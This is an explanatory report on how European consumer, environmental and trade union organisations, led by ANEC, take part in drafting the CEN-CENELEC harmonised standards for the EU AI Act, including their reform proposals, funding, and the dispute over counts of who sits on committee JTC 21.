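# How ANEC works with BEUC, ECOS, ETUC and civil society on European AI standards

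## Who writes the AI Act's standards, and what place ANEC and its allies have

ANEC is a Brussels association that represents consumers in European standardisation, the work of agreeing on technical documents that companies use to design, test and document their products. Since 2021 it has worked with other organisations to open up the writing of standards for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for deciding who gets credit, to manage risks, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. It largely leaves the practical details to standards.

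Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to contain only "essential requirements", while private standards bodies supply the technical detail. For AI, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC (which covers electrotechnology). Their members are the national standards bodies and committees of 34 countries. *How can standards help consumers trust AI?*, a 2025 ANEC factsheet, describes a difficulty in applying this method to AI. An AI system's performance depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what context, so somebody has to decide how to define and apply fundamental rights.

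### From legal requirement to standard

The process starts with a standardisation request, a Commission decision that asks the European standards bodies to write particular standards. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that follows the final law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas that the standards must cover, including risk management, datasets, human oversight, cybersecurity and the quality management of providers. The original deadline was April 2025, but the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, gives a later deadline of August 2026.

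Drafting takes place in JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its working groups write the texts, and the full committee takes the main decisions about them. European Commission officials attend, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not write. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials had this observer role. It also described a February 2025 review of all the drafts, which found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. The working groups therefore have a good deal of freedom.

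A finished draft goes to public enquiry. Any interested party may comment, but comments go through the national members. CEN counted 31 national bodies, or 91.2% of its membership, that had an online platform for comments. A Formal Vote normally follows the enquiry. Under the national delegation principle, only the national members vote, and each country forms a single position in its national standards body.

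The Commission then assesses the adopted standard against the Act and the request, using a checklist with criteria such as reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If the result is satisfactory, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes the text a harmonised standard with legal effect. A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Companies may comply in other ways, but without this presumption. The European Parliament and the member states can still object after the reference is published, and the Commission can withdraw it. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission may also adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, although in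 February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, is the clearest example so far of the whole sequence. The Commission found that the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, rested on a different idea of risk and did not suit the Act, so JTC 21 wrote a new one. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by the newsletter writer adamleonsmith, dates its public enquiry to October 2025 to January 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue record *Artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the close of the vote to 11 June 2026. According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's citation appeared on 14 October 2026, almost three and a half years after the first request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first published standard in support of the Act.

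Other drafts are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft on one of the Act's central duties, went to enquiry only in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out exceptional measures that the two bodies' technical boards had already agreed on to save time. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft ended well, the members could skip the Formal Vote, and comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard. The working groups would still see each draft and the enquiry would stay open to everyone, as CEN and CENELEC stressed, but a consumer group that comments during the enquiry may find that companies are already using the text it objected to. The law firm CMS reports that critics say the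 smaller group and shorter procedure weaken consensus.

### What counts as unwanted bias?

Bias is one example of how much the standards' drafters have to decide. Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them, but it sets no numerical limit or test. In a guide for civil society groups, written while the Act was still a proposal, ANEC noted that the text did not define "unwanted bias" and that the standardisation bodies would have to do so.

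An engineer can measure bias in an AI system in several ways, but deciding which measure matters is a judgement about fairness. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, and the system approves 60% of applicants from one part of a city and 45% from another. Whether this is a bias the supplier must remove depends partly on how bias is measured. One measure compares approval rates. Another compares the share of applicants in each district who would have repaid but were turned down, out of all those who would have repaid. The same system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone must also choose which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate.

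JTC 21 is drafting its answer as prEN 18283 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, covers bias in the data, bias that results from the algorithm's design, and bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", based on what they have specified for the system. The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. This wording gives the bank and its supplier a say in what is unwanted, but not the rejected applicant. The scope does not rule out other kinds of bias, so it is not a finished definition. Still, letting each company complete the definition for itself would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026),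 a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed the draft as under development in July 2026.

Who sits in the working groups therefore matters, but the evidence on this is poor. ANEC's guide says that industry sends the vast majority of the experts. The European Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that in a questionnaire of March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. The two statements may refer to different dates. The Commission's total also counts consumer advocates together with ministry officials and university engineers, so it shows little about how many people speak for consumers or workers. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's online platform records which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that expert. The Commission holds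 no official statistics either.

### The four Annex III organisations, and BEUC

EU law has long recognised that industry finds it easier than others to take part in standardisation. Regulation 1025/2012, the general law on European standardisation, provides for EU funding of organisations that represent weaker interests and meet the criteria in its Annex III. (The AI Act's Annex III is a separate list of high-risk uses.) Four organisations qualify: ANEC for consumers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Small Business Standards (SBS). CEN and CENELEC call ANEC, ECOS and ETUC "societal stakeholders". SBS represents small firms, and so part of industry.

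The roles and grants in the table come from the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. The grants are yearly averages for all of each organisation's standardisation work, including toys and machinery as well as AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21, early 2026 | Average yearly EU grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | Experts in all working groups, to follow the main harmonised standards | €1.37 million |
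| ECOS | Environment | Follows the work, with little part in technical discussions | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | Active in several working groups; leads the Task Group Inclusiveness, which tries to widen participation | €366,000 |
| SBS | Small businesses | Convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |

BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, is ANEC's sister organisation, but it is not an Annex III body and lacks the special rights that come with that status. In practice, ANEC has the seat in the committee. BEUC has published its own positions on the AI Act, including recommendations for the negotiations on the final text, and supports ANEC's efforts to make standardisation more inclusive.

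### A voice without a vote

CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, sets out what the four may do. They can join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts. In a working group they have the same rights as the other experts, so they can see the working documents, discuss the draft and propose text. They can comment during the enquiry and the Formal Vote. They also take part in the governing bodies of CEN and CENELEC, including the general assemblies and technical boards.

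They cannot vote. Of all these rights, the place in the working group probably matters most, because experts there try to reach consensus before anyone votes, and a well-prepared proposal can get into the text. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes an ordinary case. In June 2025 JTC 21 balloted two drafts, and on 13 June an ETUC task force met to prepare joint comments, which it sent to the responsible working group. The experts then dealt with these and many other comments in special meetings. Without a vote, an organisation that loses such an argument has to persuade national delegations one at a time, and ETUC remarks in the slides that it does not have 34 experts, one for each member.

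ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have also held a right of Opinion since 1 January 2017, which the administrative boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on in November 2016. The organisation fills in a form saying whether its view of a draft is favourable or unfavourable, and describes its part in the work and any comments it has already made. It can do this at the enquiry and again at the Formal Vote. All voters can see the Opinion while the ballot is open, and it appears next to the results afterwards. The technical boards receive a register of Opinions at each meeting, and the organisation learns of any follow-up.

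Under the CEN-CENELEC rules, however, an Opinion affects neither the outcome of the vote nor the national delegation principle, and the societal stakeholders should word it in a "sensitive and constructive way". ETUC says in the 2026 slides that the right to give an Opinion is nice to have but has "limited teeth", and it makes very little use of it. This is understandable, because delegations are free to ignore an unfavourable Opinion, and when the members skip the Formal Vote, the stakeholders lose their second chance to give one.

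### How other groups get in

ANEC's guide describes several ways for civil society organisations without Annex III status to take part in JTC 21. A group can join the AI mirror committee of its national standards body, where experts discuss the European drafts and settle their country's position. It can then ask the national body to send the group's expert to JTC 21 or to a working group. This route takes effort in each country, but it is the only one that leads to a vote. It also lets people work in their own language and gives them access to international standardisation. Mirror committees can be small. Luxembourg's had 28 delegates in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

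A European or international organisation can instead apply for liaison or partner status with CEN and CENELEC. It must show that it has technical expertise or is representative of its field. Its experts can then attend meetings, read working documents, submit technical contributions and comment on drafts, mostly as observers and always without a vote. Partners are also invited to general assemblies. The remaining route is through ANEC, whose working group on the digital society briefs the experts that ANEC sends to JTC 21. This saves a small group the work of applying, but its views reach the committee as part of a consumer position. The Commission names 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as active participants among the groups outside Annex III. Joining other bodies that write AI standards, such as ETSI or the engineers' association IEEE, gives a group only indirect influence, because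 the Commission addressed its AI request to CEN and CENELEC alone.

### What the grants pay for

The Annex III organisations spend their EU money on technical work in committees, policy work, and informing their members and the public. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC receive operating grants, which support their general running, while SBS receives action grants for specific activities. A June 2025 Commission evaluation, cited in the Commission's reply, found that EU funding covers most of the costs of taking part, including coordinating members and producing legally required reports. Funding grew between 2015 and 2023, and the workload also grew as new laws came to rely on harmonised standards. ANEC has also used money from foundations for some of its AI work.

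ETUC has few people for the number of standards involved. According to its part of the slides, it has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for all its standardisation work and between 14 and 17 experts in technical committees. Before it joins a project, ETUC asks whether the subject directly affects workers, whether it has the expertise, and whether it can afford to stay for several years. It calls the system "pay to play". A company that sends an engineer to JTC 21 can expect a return, because it will have to follow the standard to sell its product, but a trade union or consumer association earns nothing from a better standard and must find the money elsewhere.

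Groups outside Annex III depend on funding from national ministries, foundations or programmes such as the EU's StandICT. StandICT has paid over €7 million to more than 900 standards experts, an average of roughly €8,000 each. This helps with travel and some drafting time but will not pay for an expert over the several years a standard can take.

Besides money, the problems listed in the Commission's evaluation include the length of the procedures, the way European and national standards bodies govern themselves, and a shortage of people who know how standardisation works. The Annex III organisations complain that uneven participation at national level reduces their influence in Europe, which is to be expected when only national members vote. They find it even harder to contribute to international standards. Unlike in CEN and CENELEC, ETUC has no automatic right to take part in the work of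 ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Since European committees prefer to build on international standards where these fit the law, some of the text that reaches JTC 21 comes from committees where consumers and workers had even less say.

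## First joint statements and a joint reform plan, 2021 to early 2024

On 30 November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, 114 civil society organisations called on the EU institutions and member states to change it. ANEC was one of ten organisations that drafted their statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). The others included the European Disability Forum and the digital rights groups European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. BEUC was not among the drafters. Statewatch, another signatory, puts the number of organisations at 115 in its news item *EU*.

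The signatories had nine goals. They wanted the EU to be able to update all its lists of risky systems, and to ban more uses of AI, including emotion recognition, crime prediction and remote biometric identification in public places. Before deploying a high-risk system, organisations would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, and they would have to register each use in a public database. People affected by AI would have the right to an explanation and a remedy. The remaining goals concerned accessibility for people with disabilities, disclosure of resource use and emissions, better standards, and gaps in the proposal, such as an exemption for the EU's own large IT systems.

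On standards, the signatories objected that the proposal used them "to delegate key political and legal decisions about AI" to private bodies, which they considered opaque and largely dominated by industry. They made four recommendations:

- Harmonised standards should cover only genuinely technical matters. Lawmakers should keep control of everything else, including how to reduce bias.
- Standards should meet the needs of all members of society. At a minimum, they should be consistent with the standards for the European Accessibility Act.
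- Data protection authorities, equality bodies, civil society, small firms, and consumer, environmental and social groups should be represented and able to take part effectively.
- Harmonisation should not weaken national laws on matters such as transparency and non-discrimination.

The first recommendation went furthest. Lawmakers did not follow it, as shown by the standard on bias that JTC 21 is now drafting. ANEC took the same view as the recommendation in 2021, when it advised that harmonised standards should not define or apply fundamental rights, as Gornet and Maxwell recount in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024).

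Few of the organisations that signed the statement had time to work on standards, and signing up to its nine goals did not commit them to do so. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that ANEC's Chiara Giovannini asked a coalition of fifteen AI policy groups how to reword the Act's vague requirements, because she worried about how standards bodies would read them. None of the groups sent suggestions.

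### The Mercator project and its legal study

ANEC and BEUC ran a joint project, funded by the German foundation Stiftung Mercator, to bring more consumer and civil society groups into AI standardisation. BEUC's *The role of standards in artificial intelligence and future EU digital policy* explains that they tried to work within the system and change it at the same time. An expert represented consumers in the AI working groups. The project held a first webinar for a wider audience in June 2023 and offered further information to groups that wanted to get involved. ANEC's guide to the routes into JTC 21 was also for these groups. To change the system, the two organisations commissioned a legal study and followed it with a policy paper.

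The study, *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation*, came out in July 2023. Its author, Hans-W. Micklitz, a law professor at the European University Institute in Florence, held 20 interviews with people from the Commission, standards bodies, companies and consumer groups. Micklitz (2023) accepts that AI regulation needs technical standards and that industry has the expertise to write them. The opinions are his own, not those of ANEC or BEUC.

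He starts from product safety, where he thinks the combination of laws and standards has worked fairly well. Manufacturers must consider how people will foreseeably use and misuse a product, and standards can build on that. EU law also lets people claim compensation for harm from unsafe products. Even so, there were serious failures. Between 2001 and 2010, the company PIP sold hundreds of thousands of breast implants with a raised risk of rupture, and victims outside France largely failed to get compensation from the body that certified its products.

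Micklitz argues that foreseeable use offers much less guidance for AI. A bank, a clinic and a school can all use the same chatbot, and its effect on people's rights depends on how each one uses it. The AI Act still borrows the method of product safety law, and he calls the result a "pass the buck" policy. EU lawmakers invoke fundamental rights but leave standards bodies to work out what those rights require. The standards bodies are ill-equipped for this, so the task falls to stakeholder organisations and then to the company that uses the system, often a small one. If that company does not test for harm, consumers bear the risk.

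He would let standards bodies develop technical tools, such as methods for testing a system for bias, but leave decisions about values to the EU's political institutions. The Commission could not request a standard that might undermine human dignity or ultimate human control over an AI system. Before each request, it would have to check whether the subject belonged in legislation instead.

Micklitz considers three options: no change, amending Regulation 1025/2012, or reopening the AI Act and two other digital laws. He rejects the first and thinks the third has little political chance, so he drafts amendments to the Regulation, which he renames the Standardisation Governance Act. Harmonised standards would have to comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and a board of lawyers and technical experts would help check them. The Regulation would list ANEC alongside CEN and CENELEC. Stakeholder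 organisations could chair committees, vote, and veto drafts in their field, although he also suggests a weaker veto that would only oblige standards bodies to "comply or explain".

He also proposes a new type of document, the "socio-technical standard", to describe typical uses of AI and their risks. It would be free to read, but following it would not bring a presumption of conformity. This is the least certain part of his plan, because the technical experts he interviewed doubted whether it made sense to define such uses. He accepts that standards bodies would have to try it to find out.

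### The ANEC-BEUC paper of January 2024

On 23 January 2024 ANEC and BEUC published their own proposals in *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'*. They kept Micklitz's name for the law and much of his diagnosis, but asked for less power for themselves.

They first proposed a new article to keep certain matters in law. It would bar harmonised standards from defining or interpreting ethical values or Charter rights, and from dealing with religion, ideology or the domain of the social partners (employers and trade unions). A law that relies on harmonised standards would have to define its requirements precisely. Regulation 1025/2012 already contains this principle, but only in a non-binding recital. Before the Commission proposed such a law, its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, would give an opinion on whether the subject was suitable for standards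 and whether the text was specific enough.

ANEC and BEUC also wanted the Commission to decide where standards are drafted. CEN and CENELEC can hand requested work to ISO or its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. Of CENELEC's harmonised standards, 721 were identical to IEC publications, 194 drew on them and 399 did neither. Under the proposal, the Commission could insist on European drafting. If it allowed ISO or the IEC to lead, the Annex III organisations would automatically be able to take part in the international work and read the texts.

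Several recommendations concern the review of finished standards. The Commission relies on outside consultants, whose role the Regulation does not define. From 2016 to 2020, only 27.58% of their assessments were positive. ANEC and BEUC see this as a sign that the system is not delivering, although it also suggests that the consultants do not approve standards automatically. A Standardisation Scrutiny Board inside the Commission would replace them, with experts in law, accessibility, sociology and consumer issues as well as technology. The board would also look at who took part in the drafting, could give a negative assessment if one company had too much influence, and would publish its reasons. Annex III organisations would join the assessment, and the Commission would have final responsibility for compliance with EU law and the Charter.

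ANEC and BEUC also demanded that harmonised standards be free to read. They based this demand on the 2016 James Elliott case, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. Six weeks after their paper, the Court partly supported their position by finding an overriding public interest in the disclosure of four harmonised standards. However, Gornet and Maxwell note that the Court does not seem to have questioned the copyright in those standards.

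Many of the paper's proposals on participation concern the national level. Under these proposals, national standards bodies would stop charging civil society groups to participate. They would publicise each public enquiry, let anyone read the draft for free and, ideally, invite commenters to the meeting about their comments. They would also publish the names of the organisations in their mirror committees. Each member state would choose and fund a national consumer organisation for this work. Public authorities, especially those that check products on the market, would have to take part in drafting harmonised standards.

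At European level, the Regulation would name the four Annex III organisations and guarantee them free access to meetings and drafts, the right to chair any technical body, a formal right of opinion and a right of appeal at any stage. CEN and CENELEC already grant some of these rights, but under their own rules, which they can change.

The list does not include a vote or a veto. Demanding votes would have challenged the national delegation principle, which EU lawmakers had just reinforced. Since July 2023, only national bodies from the European Economic Area may decide whether to adopt a standard that the Commission has requested. An appeal is probably the strongest tool on the list, but Giovannini told Galvagna that appeals already take too much work for ANEC to use them as often as it would like.

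Under the paper's proposal, the Commission would have to ensure "an adequate level of funding" for the Annex III organisations, but ANEC and BEUC name no sum. ANEC estimates that an organisation would need three full-time experts just to follow the AI Act standards, because JTC 21 has five working groups and each can meet a couple of times a week. Philippe Saint-Aubin, an expert for ETUC, told Galvagna that each standard takes two to ten hours a month. Ten standards at their busiest stage would then take about 100 hours a month, which is less than one full-time job. His figure covers meetings, comments and reading, but not research or agreeing a position with members. ANEC's estimate covers more groups, but ANEC would be one of the organisations receiving the money.

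ANEC and BEUC suggest that industry could pay into a common fund for civil society groups at national level. They leave the Commission and the national standards bodies to work out how those bodies would fund themselves without income from selling harmonised standards. This is a serious gap in the plan, because the bodies would also lose participation fees.

### Should standards bodies decide questions about rights?

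Both the 2021 statement and the reform plan rest on the claim that standards bodies should not make choices about fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell, researchers at Télécom Paris, make a good case for this in *Internet Policy Review*. A safety standard can state the temperature a product must withstand, but a fairness standard that set an acceptable gap between groups would in effect permit a certain level of discrimination. Gornet and Maxwell argue that only regulators and judges can decide what is acceptable in a particular case.

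The choice of measure matters too, as with the bank's loan scores. In face recognition, one measure compares error rates for the groups on which a system performs best and worst. Another averages all the groups' error rates, so a system that fails badly for one group but does very well for the others can score the same as one that works reasonably well for everybody.

The strongest reply comes from people who write the standards, who say they are not making these choices. JTC 21 experts told Galvagna that they avoid interpreting rights because that is lawmakers' job. Ansgar Koene, who represents the British Standards Institution, said that his colleagues "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy". They concentrate on procedures and documentation, so a standard lists the steps a provider should take and record but sets no threshold. David Filip, another participant, said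 that a technical committee can work out how to reduce deaths from machinery, but not how much of a worker's privacy to give up to prevent an injury. If JTC 21 works this way, its experts do not want the power that ANEC and its allies are warning against.

Galvagna interviewed only a few people, before the Commission had formally adopted its request, so this is weak evidence about what the finished standards will contain. The reply also leaves the choice to the provider. If a standard describes several measures of fairness and sets no limit, the provider can pick the one that suits it and still gain a presumption of conformity. The draft scope on bias suggests that the standards may allow this, although the Commission's demand for reproducible tests suggests otherwise.

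Lawmakers can't settle everything in advance either. James Davenport, also from the British Standards Institution, gave Galvagna the example of software that shortlists job applicants. No British or EU law specifies whether the list should contain equal numbers of men and women or reflect the mix of people who applied, but the programmer needs an answer. ANEC and BEUC want precise legal requirements, yet if discrimination depends on context, no law can set a precise rule for every use of AI. Gornet and Maxwell suggest a more workable division, in which standards supply common terms, measures and procedures, and regulators and courts judge the results. ANEC is right about the limit on standards, but employers still wouldn't know which shortlist is fair if standards were banned from covering certain subjects, as it proposes.

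### The Ada Lovelace Institute's three options

Even a standard on procedures can affect people's rights. Giovannini gives the example of record-keeping, which can make it easier or harder for someone to get a remedy. Galvagna therefore sets out three ways to bring more civil society expertise into JTC 21.

The EU could add categories to Annex III, such as privacy, elections and education, and increase the funding. An organisation now qualifies only if organisations in at least two-thirds of member states have given it a mandate. None of the groups at her workshop met that condition. The Commission could also give more StandICT grants to individuals from civil society, including members of national delegations. The third option is a central hub to support people who cannot follow the work full time. ETUC already does something similar. It sends documents to Mary Towers of Britain's Trades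 Union Congress, who comments when she has time.

More participants would not necessarily have much influence. Saint-Aubin commented on a 60-page standard and found ETUC's suggestions in one footnote. Filip pointed out that industry experts are also "lucky" if one to three of their lines survive, so the single footnote does not prove that the others ignored ETUC. For questions that standards leave open, Galvagna suggests the Commission could write common specifications or give the work to a new benchmarking institute.

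ANEC shares the aim of wider participation, but it does not support all three options in the same form. ANEC and BEUC want the Commission to name extra organisations in each standardisation request instead of adding categories to Annex III. These organisations would have to be independent of industry and contribute actively. The list could change with the subject, and the organisations would not need members across Europe. They would get free access to the drafting but no guaranteed EU grant, and ANEC would keep its special status.

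The paper asks member states to consider paying the expenses of other civil society groups, and perhaps academics. This would serve a similar purpose to StandICT, which the paper does not mention. ANEC is closest to the idea of a hub, since it already supplies national consumer groups with research and positions and wants to pool scarce AI experts at European level. Giovannini told Galvagna that policymakers should either significantly increase funding for civil society or stop using standards to carry out public policy.

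## Joint work inside the AI standards committee, 2023 to 2026

SBS and ETUC began working on participation inside JTC 21 a year before ANEC and BEUC published their reform plan. On their joint initiative, the committee set up Task Group Inclusiveness in January 2023. The group started in Working Group 2, which deals with operational aspects of AI, and later moved to Working Group 1, the committee's Strategic Advisory Group, because inclusiveness concerns all of JTC 21's work. It meets monthly. According to the European Commission, SBS, civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and its own officials take an active part.

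ETUC's Philippe Saint-Aubin has chaired the group from the beginning, and ANEC's Cezara Popovici became co-chair in spring 2025. The group described its aims in a July 2024 CEN-CENELEC article, *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*. It defined inclusiveness to mean that everyone with an interest in a standard can take part effectively and that the drafters duly consider what they contribute. Most of the group's output so far supports effective participation.

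Its main product is a free newsletter, for which ETUC acts as secretariat. The first issue, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), came out in January 2024, and the thirteenth in February 2026. Subscriptions grew from just over 100 in mid-2024 to about 500 by the time of the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. The newsletter lists each working group's drafts, their stage and the dates of upcoming ballots. It cannot print the drafts because JTC 21 keeps them confidential until the public enquiry, so a reader who wants to know what a draft on bias requires has to ask a national standards body.

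In the first issue, the group urged civil society organisations to contact their national bodies and try to influence their country's vote on whether JTC 21 should start a standard on trustworthy AI. The ballot closed on 23 January, so an organisation that had never dealt with its national body had about three weeks at best to do this.

In February 2025 the group also held a webinar with Britain's AI Standards Hub on the risk management standard, attended by more than 350 people. On 22 April it held a smaller, invitation-only workshop, where the standard's editors explained its structure to civil society representatives, who could give their views before the committee's internal ballot in June.

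### Who does what

SBS holds the most senior post of the four Annex III organisations, as convenor of Working Group 2, which writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements). SBS and the societal stakeholders both want easier access to the committee, but they may disagree about what a standard should require, because a small software firm has reason to want fewer tests and less paperwork than a consumer group does.

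ETUC, a trade union body, works in several of the working groups. In June 2025 its task force prepared joint comments, which went to Working Group 2, a group led by a small-business body. ANEC has experts in every working group, including Malcolm Fisk, a professor of ageing at the University of Central Lancashire, in Working Group 1.

ECOS mostly monitors the work. ANEC, ETUC and SBS reported on their AI activities at the May 2025 plenary in Stavanger, but the task group's June 2025 newsletter does not list ECOS among the organisations that did so. ECOS is probably less active because the committee gives precedence to the standards that the Commission requested. JTC 21 has published a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI and is preparing guidelines on measuring AI's environmental impact, but neither is among those standards.

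Several organisations outside Annex III add expertise that the four lack. Equinet is the European network of equality bodies, the public institutions that deal with discrimination. The 5Rights Foundation works on children's rights online and has liaison status. ForHumanity, another non-profit, also attends plenaries, and SaferAI has attended as part of a national delegation.

Algorithm Audit is a Dutch organisation that tests AI systems for bias. Its director, Jurriaan Parie, belongs to the task group and presented a guide to "stakeholder panels" at a JTC 21 meeting. These panels would bring a wider range of people into decisions about bias. In the example of the bank's loan scores, a panel could discuss which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept, instead of leaving these decisions to the bank and its supplier.

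### ANEC's task force and the rights checklist

Since only national members vote, ANEC has put much of its effort into getting consumer advocates into national committees. It held a webinar on this in December 2023, where a project manager from the consumer council of DIN, the German standards body, explained how the council set up its own group of AI experts. Parie described Algorithm Audit's work in the Netherlands.

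In 2025 ANEC recruited its own AI and consumers Task Force of nine consumer experts from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The European AI & Society Fund, which had also supported the 2023 webinar, paid for the task force. The members met in Brussels on 28 and 29 April for training and talks with the Commission's AI Office and the CEN-CENELEC management centre. They were then to join their national mirror committees and help ANEC's experts draft comments that each member could submit in their own country.

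The choice of countries was sensible because CEN and CENELEC count votes partly by population, which gives Germany, Italy and Spain a lot of weight. However, eight countries are fewer than a quarter of the 34 in the system, and one or two consumer experts cannot decide a national position. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* gives no figure for how many of the nine joined a mirror committee or got a comment adopted there. ANEC planned the task force as a pilot until the end of 2025, a short period compared with the time it takes to write a standard.

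On 3 October 2025 ANEC held an online training session on fundamental rights and the AI Act standards, again with money from the fund. Participants worked through a case on AI in financial services and received a fundamental rights checklist. ANEC intended civil society groups to use the checklist during public enquiries to test whether a draft standard protects people's rights and to prepare their comments.

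The timing was good, because on 14 October Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on the quality management draft, the first of the requested standards to go to enquiry. A checklist also suits organisations that know a lot about discrimination or consumer law but have never read a technical standard. Its weakness is that an enquiry comes late in the process. The task group's September 2025 newsletter reported more than 1,100 comments on an earlier version of this draft, and the working group was already dealing with them when the training took place. Anyone who first saw the text in the enquiry was asking the experts to reopen compromises they had only just reached.

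### Two counts of who takes part

It is difficult to say how much these efforts have changed the committee's membership, because the two available counts seem to contradict each other. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total, according to Kroet's Euronews article *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Civil society accounted for 9%, or about 13 people, and academics for 16%.

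In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical work. It added that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts and that official figures did not exist yet. Corporate Europe Observatory later complained to the Ombudsman. By February 2026, the Commission was instead citing the task group's survey as showing that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

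The task group ran that survey from 14 to 31 March 2025. It asked members about their nationality, gender and experience, the interests they represented and the time they spent on the work. ETUC (2025) explained that the group would compare the answers with attendance records from plenary meetings. Of 195 eligible participants, 146 (75%) replied. JTC 21 cautions that it cannot fully guarantee that the sample is representative.

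| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Task group survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | March 2025 |
| People covered | 143 members it identified | 146 replies from 195 participants |
| Who classified them | Outside researchers | The participants themselves |
| Consultants | Counted with companies | May appear as "independents" |
| Main result | 55% companies and consultancies, 9% civil society | More than half civil society, public authorities, academics and independents |

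A change in membership is unlikely to explain the difference, because the survey and the Commission's statement that industry had the majority were only about two months apart.

The two results more likely differ because of how consultants were classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them on the corporate side, which makes sense if their clients are AI companies. A self-employed consultant may well tick "independent" in a survey. If all 24 consultancy representatives in the first count had done so, companies would fall to 38% of the 143 members and everyone else would be 62%, so both results could describe the same people.

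Non-replies may also have skewed the result. "More than half" of 146 replies means at least 74 people. If the 49 participants who did not reply all worked for industry, those 74 would be only 38% of the committee. That is an extreme case, but people who care about inclusiveness may have been more willing to answer a survey about it. In its reply, the Commission presents the result as a fact about all the experts in JTC 21, which the survey cannot establish.

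Corporate Europe Observatory's count has a similar problem. The committee's membership list is not public, so the researchers had to identify members themselves, and they found 143 of more than 200. They may have missed some types of participant more often than others. But they also found a large corporate presence in three national committees, which help to decide how countries vote. Experts with corporate interests made up 56% of the committee in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands.

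The 9% figure is more useful to ANEC and its allies because it is the only one that separates civil society from ministries and universities. Neither figure measures influence. An engineer paid to work full-time on standards can attend every meeting, while a charity volunteer may attend only twice a year, but each counts as one expert.

### From the Copenhagen proposals to the 2026 drafts

The task group reported its survey results and proposals for improving participation to the JTC 21 plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered. A Bluesky post shared by CEN-CENELEC (2025) shows ANEC, as co-chair, presenting the proposals. The proposals included more inclusive national committees, greater public awareness of standardisation, and clear performance indicators.

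The group had already planned in its July 2024 article to propose such indicators, so that each working group could evaluate its own practice and monitor its progress. ANEC was still asking for them 16 months later, which suggests that the working groups had not adopted them. The indicators could be useful if they covered both parts of the group's definition. For example, they could record how many consumer experts attended a meeting, which is easy to count, and how many of their comments the editors accepted.

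At the plenary, Commission officials stressed the tight deadlines and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. They supported the measures CEN and CENELEC had adopted in October to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC said it had consulted the Annex III organisations on this decision, but the task group's November 2025 newsletter reported that some experts in the working groups had concerns. The JTC 21 chair drew up an implementation plan in response. ANEC's and ETUC's established experts could qualify for the small groups that were to finish the delayed drafts, but the people ANEC had just trained would find it harder because they had little record of activity.

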